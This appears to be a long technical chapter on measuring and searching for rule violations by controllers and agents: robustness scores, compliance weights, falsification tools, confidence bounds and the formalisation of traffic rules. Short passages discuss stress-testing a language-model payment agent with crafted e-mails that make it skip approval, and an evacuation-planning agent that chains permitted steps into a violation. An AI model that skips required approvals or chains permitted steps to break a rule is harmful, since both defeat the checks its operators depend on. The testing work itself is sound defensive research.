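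In cart-pole, a standard exercise, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require the cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole to lean by less than 12 degrees. They point out that the robustness can't exceed 0.1, the margin of a centred cart. If the program measures the angle in degrees, the pole above a centred cart can lean by up to 11.9 degrees before the robustness changes. If it uses radians, the 12-degree limit becomes about 0.21 and the robustness starts to fall at a lean of about 6.3 degrees.

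The usual remedy is to normalise by dividing each margin by a reference value. If the engineer divides by the limits themselves, 2 metres and 10 km/h, the fast run scores 0.1 and the slow run 0.2. If the engineer divides the distance margin by the sensor's range of 20 metres instead, the fast run scores 0.025 and the slow run 0.02, so the order reverses again. Normalising makes the conversion between metres and km/h deliberate rather than accidental, but somebody still has to choose it. The normalised score also has no unit, so the engineer has to convert it back to metres to use the guarantee about a sensor error of 0.4 metres.

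### Slack in time, averages and smooth versions

Time robustness measures how much the timing of a run could change before the verdict changes. Donzé and Maler defined it as the largest shift of the whole signal, earlier or later, that leaves the verdict unchanged, and Rodionova and colleagues later allowed each signal to shift by a different amount. If a robot must reach its dock within 10 seconds and arrives after 8, it could arrive up to 2 seconds later and still meet the deadline. Time robustness does not account for distance. If a robot stays 2.01 metres from a person throughout, its run can shift by any amount without breaking the 2-metre rule, although the robot is a centimetre from a violation. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines timing and distance by taking the lowest ordinary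 robustness over all delays up to a chosen limit.

Other repairs replace the minimum. If all M margins are positive, the arithmetic-geometric mean adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. Otherwise it averages all M margins, counting positive ones as zero. Varnai and Dimarogonas print the second formula with negative margins counted as zero instead, but that would give violating runs a score of zero or more and contradict their own statement that the sign is reliable.

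This mean gives different scores to runs that the minimum scored the same. The run with one breach of half a metre in five readings scores −0.5 / 5 = −0.1, and the run with five such breaches scores −0.5. The conjunction with one margin of 1 and five of 10 rises to about 7.3, while the one with six margins of 1 stays at 1. However, the score no longer guarantees that signals within that distance also satisfy the rule. The original robot run, with margins of 3, 2, 0.5, 1 and 4, scores about 1.8, but a change of 0.6 metres at the third reading would break the rule.

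Training methods that follow the slope of a score work best with smooth functions, and a minimum has a kink wherever two margins are equal. The log-sum-exp version removes the kinks:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most (log n)/β below it, so a larger β makes it more accurate. The error can change the sign of the score. With five margins of 0.1 and β = 10, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, a negative score for a run that obeys the rule. With 1,000 margins and the same β, the error can reach 0.69.

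Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no replacement for the minimum can be smooth everywhere, always have the right sign, and return the common value when all margins are equal. With two margins, if one is zero and the other is positive, the score must be zero, because it changes sign when the zero margin does. So if both margins start at zero and only one grows, the score stays at zero. A smooth score must then also have zero slope at that starting point when both margins grow together. But the score must equal ε when both margins equal ε, which gives a slope of one and contradicts smoothness.

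Each version therefore involves a trade-off. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and Saha, 2022) compares several, including its own SSS (smoothened summation subtraction) and the softmax version that Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed.

| Replacement for "and" | Sign matches the verdict | Rises if one of several equal margins rises | Smooth everywhere |
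|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | no | no |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax | yes | yes | no |
| Log-sum-exp | no | yes | yes |
| SSS | no | yes | yes |

The table differs from Singh and Saha's in one entry. They list log-sum-exp as failing the test in the third column, but its slope with respect to each of n equal margins is 1/n, which is positive. In practice, a margin well above the minimum has very little influence when β is large.

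Singh and Saha argue that a training reward doesn't need the right sign, and in their experiments SSS trained better controllers than the alternatives. A test oracle does need the right sign, because the sign determines whether a run passes. Singh and Saha evaluate the finished controllers with the ordinary minimum, and a tester can do the same, using a smooth or averaged score only to rank runs whose verdicts are already known.

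### Counting edits in event traces

The payment agent's log has no margins because an approval either occurred or did not, so the natural value for a proposition is plus infinity when it is true and minus infinity when it is false. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci et al., 2026) uses this convention. The minimum and maximum of infinite values are also infinite, so under the rule "no transfer before approval" every compliant run scores plus infinity and every violating run scores minus infinity. Using 1 and −1 instead would still only separate compliant runs from violating ones.

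Silvetti and colleagues obtain finite values for rules with time limits by measuring the slack in the timestamps. In their example, a response must come between 10 and 20 time units after a request. If the request comes at time 5, the permitted window runs from 15 to 25, so a response at 16 is 1 unit from the nearest edge and a response at 20 is 5 units from it. They prove that the value can't change by more than the sum of all changes to the timestamps, as long as the order of events stays the same. Suppose a company requires a transfer within 24 hours of each approval, and the agent makes the transfer after 23 hours, leaving one hour of slack. If the clock that recorded the approval was off by 20 minutes and the clock that recorded the transfer was off by 30, the transfer still met the limit, because the errors total only 50 minutes. This method does not help with the payment rule itself,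 because that rule sets no time limit and its value stays infinite.

Another approach is to count the fewest edits that would turn the trace into one that satisfies the rule. Researchers call this problem trace alignment. It uses the fact, on which *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) also relies, that a finite-trace formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton for the fresh-approval rule accepts a trace that ends in Locked or Open rather than Violated. Starting in Locked, the program can at each point:

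- keep the next event at no cost and move the automaton accordingly;
- delete the next event at a cost of 1 and leave the automaton where it is;
- insert an event at a cost of 1, which moves the automaton but not the position in the trace.

Each pair of a trace position and an automaton state is a node in a graph, and each option is an edge with a cost. The distance from the rule is the cost of the cheapest path that gets through the whole trace and ends in Locked or Open. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds it. For the violating run, in which the agent asks for approval, pays and only then gets the approval, the lowest costs are:

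| Position in the trace | Cheapest way to be in Locked | Cheapest way to be in Open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first event | 0 | 1 |
| After the request | 0 | 1 |
| After the transfer | 1 | 2 |
| After the approval | 2 | 1 |

The run needs an edit at the transfer, because keeping it while in Locked leads to Violated, and no path leads out of that state. The program can delete the transfer and stay in Locked, or it can insert an approval earlier and keep the transfer, which then moves the automaton from Open to Locked. Either option takes one edit. The late approval then moves the automaton to Open without another edit, so the run is one edit from obeying the rule.

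A small automaton keeps the graph small. With a three-state automaton, a trace of 10,000 events gives about 30,000 nodes. *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* generalises the calculation by leaving open how to combine the weights along a path and how to combine the paths. Adding the weights along each path and taking the path with the smallest total gives the edit count. Replacing the sum with the largest weight on each path measures the worst single deviation, as ordinary robustness does.

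Under the fresh-approval rule, a run with three unapproved transfers and no approvals is three edits from compliance, so the distance reflects the number of breaches, unlike the infinite values. The original rule requires only that some approval come first, so the same run is one edit from compliance: inserting an approval at the start covers all three transfers. This is a strange repair, since the agent can't produce the manager's approval by itself. If an engineer gives the insertion of an approval a weight of 10 and leaves each deletion at 1, the lowest-weight repair is to delete all three transfers, and the distance is 3.

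Edit counts can't distinguish near misses from other compliant runs. Every compliant run needs zero edits to satisfy the rule and one edit to break it, because inserting a transfer at the start is always enough. The number of edits needed to break the rule is therefore 1 for both the careful agent and the agent that paid a second after the approval arrived.

### Compliance scores and reference traces

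An agent usually has to obey many rules, and testers often want one number for all of them. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use a weighted compliance score for language-model agents that call tools. Each rule has a positive weight, and the score of a trace is:

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The score ranges from 0, when the agent breaks every rule, to 1, when it breaks none. Elkoussy and Perez say that the formalism does not determine the weights. Suppose the payment agent must get approval before a transfer, file the invoice, and send the supplier a confirmation. In one run it skips only the approval, and in another it gets the approval but skips the filing and the confirmation.

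| Weights for approval, filing, confirmation | Skips the approval | Forgets filing and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

With equal weights, the agent that paid without permission looks twice as good as the forgetful one. The order reverses if the approval rule has more weight than the other two rules combined. The traces alone don't determine the ranking, so a published score means little unless the weights are published too.

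Elkoussy and Perez sort their rules into six layers. Their benchmark gives about 73% of the weight to the layers for the order and number of tool calls, and little to the exact arguments of each call, so that one early arithmetic mistake does not ruin the rest of the score. This is reasonable for their synthetic arithmetic tasks but could be dangerous for the payment agent. An agent that makes the right calls in the right order but enters the wrong account number loses at most 27% of its score.

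The score also depends on how the author divides up the requirements. One misplaced call counts twice if it breaks both a rule about the overall sequence and a rule about a pair of calls. But breaking a rule 100 times lowers the score no more than breaking it once. Rules that hold because nothing happened count in full. With the weights 5, 1 and 1, an agent that does nothing still scores 0.71, because it made no unapproved transfer.

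When Elkoussy and Perez use the score as a training reward, they add a term for the distance to a reference trace, a correct sequence of calls that a program generates for each task. Inserting a call, deleting one, or replacing one with a call to a different tool adds 1 to the distance, and calling the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. A distance of d gives a reward term of e^(−d). A payment to the wrong account is therefore at distance 0.5 and gets 0.61, while a run that pays correctly but reads the invoice twice is at distance 1 and gets only 0.37.

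The distance to a reference trace is therefore a different quantity from the distance to a rule. The payment agent's compliant and violating runs contain the same events, but turning one into the other takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion. The violating run is only one edit from satisfying the rule, because the rule accepts many other traces. A reference trace is useful when there is essentially one right way to do the task, as in a generated benchmark. When several ways are acceptable, scoring against a reference trace penalises an agent for choosing a different one from the reference.

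### Distances between two rules

All of these measures compare a trace with a rule. Strictly speaking, a mathematical distance compares two things of the same kind and is the same in both directions. *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (2020) therefore notes that comparing an element with a set does not give a true distance. Two rules are of the same kind, and a distance between them can show how much a rewritten or automatically translated formula differs from the intended one.

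Madsen and colleagues define two distances between STL rules. They assume that the measured values are bounded, that each predicate limits a single quantity and that all time limits are finite. To find the Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance, one measures the gap from each signal that satisfies the first rule to the nearest signal that satisfies the second, and records the largest gap. One then swaps the rules, repeats this and keeps the larger result. For example, the two rules might be "always at least 2 metres" and "always at least 2.5 metres". Every signal that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the other, so the gap in that direction is 0. In the other direction, the largest gap is 0.5 metres, from a signal that stays at exactly 2 metres, so the distance between the rules is 0.5 metres.

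The other distance is based on the volume of the set of signals that satisfy exactly one of the two rules. The two distances can differ greatly. If a revised rule exempts one second in an hour, its Pompeiu-Hausdorff distance from the original is 2 metres, because the robot may touch someone during that second. The volume-based distance depends on how much of the hour is exempt. Madsen and colleagues leave the choice to the user and suggest a weighted average of the two. Both distances are zero for formulas that look different but accept the same signals.

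*A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) defines the measure of a formula as the share of all possible traces that satisfy it. For example, a formula with two propositions that constrains only the first step and allows three of the four combinations of truth values has measure 3/4. The distance between two formulas is the share of traces that satisfy exactly one of them.

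If all combinations of *approved* and *transfer* count equally, half of the traces have an approval at the first step and so satisfy the payment rule. A quarter have a transfer without an approval and violate it. The remaining quarter have neither, and the same division applies to them at the next step. The share s of satisfying traces therefore solves s = 1/2 + s/4, which gives s = 2/3.

The same calculation gives 2/3 for the mistaken formula (¬*transfer*) U *approved*, which fails when the manager rejects the invoice and the agent correctly pays nothing. The correct and mistaken formulas differ only on endless traces that contain neither an approval nor a transfer. These make up a zero share of all traces, so the distance between the formulas is zero. In a real company, rejected invoices may be common, and the mistaken formula would then produce many false alarms. The distance doesn't reflect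 this because its calculation treats every combination of events as equally likely.

### Harm and probability

Íncer Romeo and colleagues deliberately weight all traces equally, so the share of traces that break the payment rule, one third, is not the probability that an agent will break it. An agent that always waits for approval, for example, never produces any of those traces.

A robustness margin of 0.5 metres guarantees the same verdict for every run within 0.5 metres of the recorded one, but it doesn't measure how often the agent will produce a run outside that range. Controllers with higher average robustness can also break the rule more often. A controller with robustness 0.1 in every run averages 0.1 and never breaks the rule, while one with robustness 3 in nine runs out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth averages 2.65 and breaks it 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore use separate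 training objectives for the probability of reaching a required robustness and for the average robustness.

These numbers also don't measure harm. An unapproved transfer is one edit from compliance whether the agent sends 200 euros or 2 million. The robot's robustness is −0.5 at a distance of 1.5 metres whether it is creeping past a worker or driving at full speed. An engineer can account for some of this by adding the amount or the speed to the rule, or by adjusting the weights of a compliance score, but the estimate of harm then comes from the engineer. Elkoussy and Perez add that a harmful procedure is still harmful when an agent follows it perfectly. If the company's rule allowed managers to approve their own invoices, an agent that helped a manager steal could have a compliance score of 1.

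## How are rule-breaking runs found?

Falsification is a search for test conditions under which an agent breaks its specification. It usually relies on robustness to choose each new test, and it works as a loop:

1. Choose starting conditions and disturbances, such as the delivery robot's position and the paths of the people around it.
2. Run the agent in a simulator.
3. Compute the robustness of the trace.
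4. If the robustness is negative, stop and keep the test as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, let an optimiser propose the next test from the results so far, and return to step 2.

The loop uses only the tests and their scores, so it also works for a neural network whose internals nobody can interpret.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a simulated car. The rule is that the car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test is ten numbers that set the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three over a 50-second run. The robustness is 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, so the robustness is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so the robustness is about −0.2 and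 the search stops.

Random tests rarely find this violation. If a program picks each throttle value uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the first three values all exceed 95 in only one test out of 8,000, and even three values of 100 were not quite enough to cause the violation.

### How the search methods compare

The car has a conventional controller, but researchers use it widely to compare falsification tools. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, includes it alongside several systems with learned controllers. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Each tool had ten trials per rule, most with a limit of 1,500 simulations, and a separate program checked many of the reported violations.

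The table covers three rules. The first limits the car's speed, and the second limits its engine speed during the first 10 seconds. The third applies to a neural network that moves a levitating magnet to a requested position. Whenever the magnet is outside its tolerance, it must return within 2 seconds and then stay inside for a full second. Each cell gives the number of successful trials and the mean number of simulations in those trials.

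| Search method (tool) | Car speed | Engine speed | Magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, mean 18.8 | 10 of 10, mean 277.2 |
| Simulated annealing (ATheNA) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, mean 83.4 | 10 of 10, mean 52.9 |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 5 of 10, mean 1,131.7 | 10 of 10, mean 13.7 | 10 of 10, mean 75.9 |
| Tree search (ForeSee) | 8 of 10, mean 472.6 | 7 of 10, mean 52.4 | 10 of 10, mean 126.6 |
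| Trained adversary (CRLFal) | 10 of 10, mean 30.7 | 10 of 10, mean 20.7 | no result |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10, mean 1 | 10 of 10, mean 1 | 10 of 10, mean 158.2 |

Random sampling ignores the scores, so it rarely finds violations that occupy a very small share of the possible tests. When violations are common, it is hard to improve on. On the engine-speed rule, it needed fewer than a quarter as many simulations as annealing. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) therefore excludes the easiest benchmarks, those where random sampling finds a violation in more than half of its repetitions with 75 executions each. It also excludes two of the hardest, where at most one tool had found a violation.

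Simulated annealing changes one test at a time and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of tests and modify or recombine the best ones. Both stall when small changes leave the score the same, or when every small change makes it worse and the violation is far away. ATheNA failed to find a violation of the speed rule even though its developers had added a hand-written score favouring high throttle and little braking.

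Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks a test where the predicted robustness is low or very uncertain. This is useful when each simulation takes hours. It works less well when a test has many parameters or the robustness jumps abruptly, because each result gives little information about the untested points. The figures in the table also understate the performance of ConBO-LS, which had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the rules for the same system.

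Tree search usually builds a test as a sequence of choices and spends more simulations on the branches with the best results. It stalls when an early choice has no visible effect until much later. ForeSee instead builds its tree from the formula. It chooses which part of the rule to measure, then uses an evolutionary optimiser to lower that part's robustness. This avoids the problem of differing units, where an engine speed in the thousands can hide a change in road speed.

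The language model's success on the car depends on the names of the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with their own tool, LLM-Falsifier. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, a small model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a run that broke the speed rule, and it failed in one trial out of ten. When the prompt also contained the rule and names such as "throttle" and "brake", the same model needed an average of 1.4 simulations and never failed. Compared with the 2025 competition tools, LLM-Falsifier with a larger model came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 rules. On the magnet, however, it succeeded in only one trial out of ten within its limit of 100 simulations. Random sampling succeeded in every trial on the same version of that benchmark, after an average of 38.6 simulations.

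Other tools add a second score for cases where robustness gives little guidance. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, which tests controllers that contain neural networks. FalsifyAI queues tests that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. It then uses hill climbing to find tests similar to the queued ones but with lower robustness. The queue can keep growing while robustness stays flat. However, researchers dispute whether neuron coverage is a good measure of thorough testing.

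*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) finds that the tools in the 2024 competition had nearly the same success rates but varied considerably in how many simulations they needed. Khandait and colleagues name no winner for 2026, and some of the tools need tuning for each rule. A tester with an unfamiliar agent therefore has good reason to start with random sampling and then try more than one search method.

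### Adversaries that react during the run

A test can fix every disturbance in advance, or an adversary can choose each disturbance after observing what the agent has just done. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train such an adversary. At each step the adversary selects a disturbance, and the simulator advances and reports whether a failure has occurred. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites an application by Lee and colleagues, who searched for the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision under a prototype collision-avoidance system.

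The adversary's reward usually includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so that it favours likely failures. A run that ends without a failure gets a penalty that depends on how close it came to one. For example, a collision might follow either one severe gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or two independent moderate gusts with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The two moderate gusts have a joint probability of 1 in 400, so the adversary gets a higher reward for them. This ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. The adversary can also keep producing the same collision, because this reward doesn't favour new kinds of failure.

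CRLFal, the trained adversary in the table, rewards its learner after each part of a run, based on how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. This gives the learner much more to learn from than rewards given only at the end of a run.

An adversary in a driving test can cause a collision that no controller could have avoided, for example by swerving into the tested car from the side. *Dynasto* (2026) discards failures in which the adversary gets unrealistically close or makes physically implausible manoeuvres. It optimises the starting conditions as well as the adversary's behaviour. On the same test budget, it found about 60% to 70% more valid failures than a reinforcement-learning adversary alone. It then grouped hundreds of failures by how the cars interacted, and found about 20% more groups than a competing method. The number of groups is probably more useful than the number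 of failures for repairing the controller, because many collisions may have the same cause.

### Testing a game-playing agent from dangerous states

Tappler and colleagues (2022) instead looked for dangerous situations in the environment and then put the agent into them. Their paper, *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, presents one of the first testing frameworks designed for reinforcement-learning agents. Their agents played the video game Super Mario Bros., and the safety rule was that the agent must never reach an unsafe state, which here means losing a life. In temporal logic this is G ¬*unsafe*, with one proposition and no conditions on order or timing.

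The method starts with a depth-first search of the game, without the agent. The search tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and backtracks whenever Mario loses a life. Once it completes the level, the successful path becomes the reference trace. If the game has random outcomes, the search repeats each action often enough for all of them to occur with a chosen confidence c. This takes log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions, where p is the probability of the rarest outcome. For p = 10% and c = 90%, that is 22 repetitions, rounded up.

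The search also yields boundary states. In a boundary state the agent can still survive, but a wrong action may lead to a state from which no policy could save it. In practice, the program marks the states on the reference trace just before the points where the search had to backtrack. Tappler and colleagues built three kinds of test suite from them:

- The simple suite replays the reference trace up to each boundary state and then lets the agent take over.
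- The interval suite also hands over control a few steps before or after the boundary state.
- The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from the boundary state, tries every combination of k actions, and then hands over control.

The agent failed a test if it lost a life within 40 steps of taking over. Each test ran ten times, because the game and the agent could both behave randomly.

The agents came from a public tutorial and differed in the actions available to them. After 80,000 training episodes, twice the recommended number, every suite still found violations in every agent. On the simple suite, the agent with the most actions failed about 38% of the time. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10% of the time. The interval suite found violations at two boundary states where the simple suite found none. On the game's second level, even the agent with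 two moves failed almost every time at several boundary states.

These percentages are failure rates in situations that the testers chose for being dangerous. They do not measure how often Mario dies in ordinary play, where the agent may rarely reach such situations.

A second set of tests measured performance. Starting from the reference trace, a genetic algorithm created 50 generations of 50 action sequences by inserting, removing, changing and appending actions, and sometimes by joining parts of two sequences. Sequences that visited new states and earned high rewards were more likely to be selected. Tappler and colleagues kept the best sequence from each generation, replayed beginnings of different lengths, and let the agent finish. They compared the agent's reward with the reward from continuing the original sequence. After 20,000 training episodes, no agent earned close to as much reward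 as the sequences. After 80,000, only the agent with two moves earned more than the sequences when starting from early points in the level. The search took minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing took a few hours, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

Agents with higher rewards tended to fail less often, with a correlation of −0.7, but reward was not a reliable substitute for the safety tests. Among agents trained for 20,000 episodes, the safest had the lowest reward. Tappler and colleagues also tried a reward scheme that penalized losing a life more heavily relative to the other rewards. After 20,000 episodes, this scheme had raised the failure rate in all but one comparison.

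The method needs a simulator that can replay actions and a task that the search can solve. It would be hard to use for the payment agent if the simulated manager replied differently each time.

### What a search without violations shows

A search that finds no violation may have missed one. The ARCH-COMP competition includes a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, and the condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. No tool in the 2026 competition reported a violation, but FReaK, which did not take part that year, had found one in all ten trials in 2025, after 45.1 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simplified mathematical model to earlier runs and calculates which inputs would break the rule in that model.

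One 2026 tool, Part-X, also estimates what fraction of the input space leads to violations. It divides the space into regions, fits a statistical model to each, and reports bounds on that fraction with a nominal confidence of 95%. Part-X reported an upper bound of zero on the version of the condenser benchmark in which FReaK found a violation. On a rule about the distances between five cars, Part-X found violations in nine of its ten trials and still reported an upper bound of zero. The bounds depend on the fitted models, which can miss a very small violating region.

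Independent random runs give a more dependable bound. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, the probability that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p) to the power of N. For a violation rate of 1% this is 0.99 to the power of N. It drops to 5% or less when

N ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so a tester needs 299 clean runs. This is the formula that Tappler and colleagues use for repetitions, with a different purpose.

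| Violation rate to exclude | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same numbers. The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true rate is 1% or higher, at most 5% of 299-run test series will contain no violations. A single violation raises the number of runs required for a rate of 1% from 299 to 473, provided the tester planned for 473 in advance. If the developers then retrain the agent, the earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different policy.

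A result with no violations also applies only to the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Random sampling found no violations of the car's speed rule in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each. With 95% confidence, these 15,000 clean runs imply that fewer than about 0.02% of such random inputs break the rule. Yet the trained adversary broke it after about 31 simulations on average. Violations are rare among random pedal movements but easy to reach with steady full throttle. Holding full throttle for 20 seconds may be much more common among drivers joining a motorway than among random inputs.

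*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies the same calculation to robustness. If a tester draws 299 starting states independently and uniformly, and the lowest robustness in the resulting runs is 0.3 metres, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs from starting states drawn this way have a robustness of 0.3 metres or more.

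One training method shows why it matters how test conditions are chosen. Researchers first test a safe controller while adding random noise to its commands. They then train an agent that may change the commands within the same limits. They test again after training because the agent chooses its changes deliberately, so the result for random noise may not hold for it.

When an optimiser chooses the tests, each test depends on earlier scores, so the tests are not independent, and they don't come from the distribution of interest. If the optimiser gets stuck and runs 299 nearly identical tests, they may provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, 40 violations in 100 guided tests do not show that the agent fails 40% of the time in use. A tester who wants both a counterexample and a failure rate can search for the counterexample first, then estimate the rate from a fresh random sample.

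### Estimating a violation rate

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate how often violations occur in use. The tester needs to know, for each condition x, its probability in use, p(x), and its probability in the tests, q(x). Each violation under x gets weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimated violation rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

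Suppose the warehouse floor is wet in 1% of the robot's runs, but the tester draws wet and dry floors with equal probability. A violation on a wet floor then has weight 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If 1,000 tests include 500 on wet floors with 100 violations and 500 on dry floors with none, the estimated violation rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%. Ordinary sampling of 1,000 runs would have produced about ten on wet floors and two violations, too few for a precise estimate.

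After 500 clean runs on dry floors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate there is still almost 0.6%, three times the overall estimate. The weights also cannot correct for conditions that never occur in the tests. Most of the optimisers in the competition choose their tests without a known q(x), so a tester cannot simply reweight their results afterwards.

Statistical model checking estimates or tests the probability that a system satisfies a temporal formula. It draws independent runs from a fixed distribution, gives each trace to a monitor, and applies a statistical test to the verdicts. It can check a requirement such as "the probability of an unapproved transfer is below one in a thousand" without a graph of the agent's states. Its answer has a known chance of error, whereas ordinary model checking gives a proof.

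If the tester wants to estimate a rate to within ε with error probability δ, a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs, whatever the true rate.

A sequential test often needs fewer runs than a test with a fixed sample size, because the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a tester must decide between violation rates of 0.1% and 1%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The tester tracks the probability of the results so far under the higher rate, divided by their probability under the lower rate. Each clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.999, and each violation multiplies it by 10. The tester accepts the lower rate when the ratio falls to 1/19 and the higher rate when it reaches 19. If there are no violations,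 the test ends after 326 runs. Two violations within the first 150 runs are enough to accept the higher rate.

### Does the loop work for language-model agents?

Steering a search is harder when the input is text. A throttle setting of 80 usually produces a speed between those produced by 70 and 90. But the payment agent reads invoices and e-mails, where changing one word can reverse an instruction and rewriting a whole paragraph may have no effect on what the agent does.

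A language model could write the variations. GLLMPro and LLM-Falsifier already give a model the rule and the scores of earlier tests and ask it for the next test, and a tester could ask for a new invoice in the same way. But both tools were built to test simulated machines, and their tests are lists of numbers, so their results don't show whether the method would find the wording that makes an agent skip approval.

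A flat violation distance is a more serious obstacle. Under the rule "no transfer before approval", all compliant runs get the same score, so even 50 of them give the optimiser no basis for choosing the next invoice. The car benchmark's gear-change rules have a milder version of this problem, because gears are whole numbers and the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. LLM-Falsifier found no violations of two of the four gear rules in ten trials. Random sampling, with its larger budget, found violations of one in one trial and of the other in three. FReaK found violations of both in every trial, in fewer than nine simulations on average, so a method that relies on a model of the system can get past a plateau.

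Some rules for language-model agents provide a gradual score of how close a run comes to breaking them. If the agent must pay invoices within 24 hours of approval, the remaining time shows which invoices come closest to a violation. A rule that takes several steps to break can also provide such a score. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo description, and then sends the aircraft across. Each step is permissible on its own, but the combination breaks the rule. A search could count how many of these steps the agent takes in each scenario and build on the scenarios where it gets furthest.

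Another way to score an e-mail is to run the agent on it repeatedly and count the violations. An e-mail that makes the agent skip approval in 3 out of 20 runs is a better starting point than one that never does. But at 50 cents per run, testing 100 e-mails 20 times each costs 1,000 dollars. There is also about an 82% chance that an e-mail that causes a violation 1% of the time will cause none in 20 runs.

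Kekatos and colleagues use randomised scenarios, without a temporal-logic distance to guide the search. They draw 400 per domain, varying details such as the timing of an authorisation, the content of a record and where the violating step occurs in an otherwise permissible sequence. Because the scenario supplies the violating step, these tests measure how well the monitor stops violations. A separate experiment replaces the planner with a language model. LLM-Falsifier and GLLMPro do use a temporal-logic distance to guide the search, but the language model does the searching. None of these studies uses such a distance to search for violations by a language-model agent.

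Testing an agent on random scenarios can put an upper bound on its violation rate. If a tester draws 400 independent scenarios from the agent's expected workload and finds no violations, the violation rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

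## How does a written rule become a formula?

Every search and error bound described so far starts from a finished formula. But the rule usually exists first as a sentence in a company policy or a statute, and someone has to translate it into a formula. Traffic law provides good examples because researchers have published formal versions of many of its rules.

The German road traffic regulations require drivers to overtake only on the left. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalise this and other rules for dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must do). They then collect the exceptions, add their negations to the premise, and break everything down into propositions. The result has the form G (premise → conclusion).

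### Two definitions of overtaking

The regulations do not define overtaking. An earlier formalisation by Rizaldi and colleagues defines it as changing lanes, passing a vehicle and returning to the original lane. German courts count passing alone as overtaking, and Esterle and colleagues follow the courts.

Two propositions are enough to compare these definitions on a simplified two-lane carriageway, where the other car stays in the left lane. *Right* is true when the tested car is in the lane to the right of the other car, and *ahead* is true when it is ahead of the other car. If passing counts as overtaking, the rule is:

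G ¬( *right* ∧ ¬*ahead* ∧ X (*right* ∧ *ahead*) )

If overtaking requires the full manoeuvre, the rule is:

G ¬( ¬*right* ∧ ¬*ahead* ∧ X (*right* ∧ (*right* U (¬*right* ∧ *ahead*))) )

The two formulas disagree on this run:

| Step | What the tested car does | True propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the other car in the left lane | none |
| 1 | Moves to the right lane | *right* |
| 2 | Draws level | *right* |
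| 3 | Pulls ahead | *right*, *ahead* |
| 4 | Stays in the right lane until the run ends | *right*, *ahead* |

The car violates the first formula because it is in the right lane when it goes from not ahead at step 2 to ahead at step 3. The second formula holds because the car never returns to the left lane. A monitor would evaluate either formula correctly, so the results differ because the formulas interpret the law differently.

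### Thresholds and exceptions

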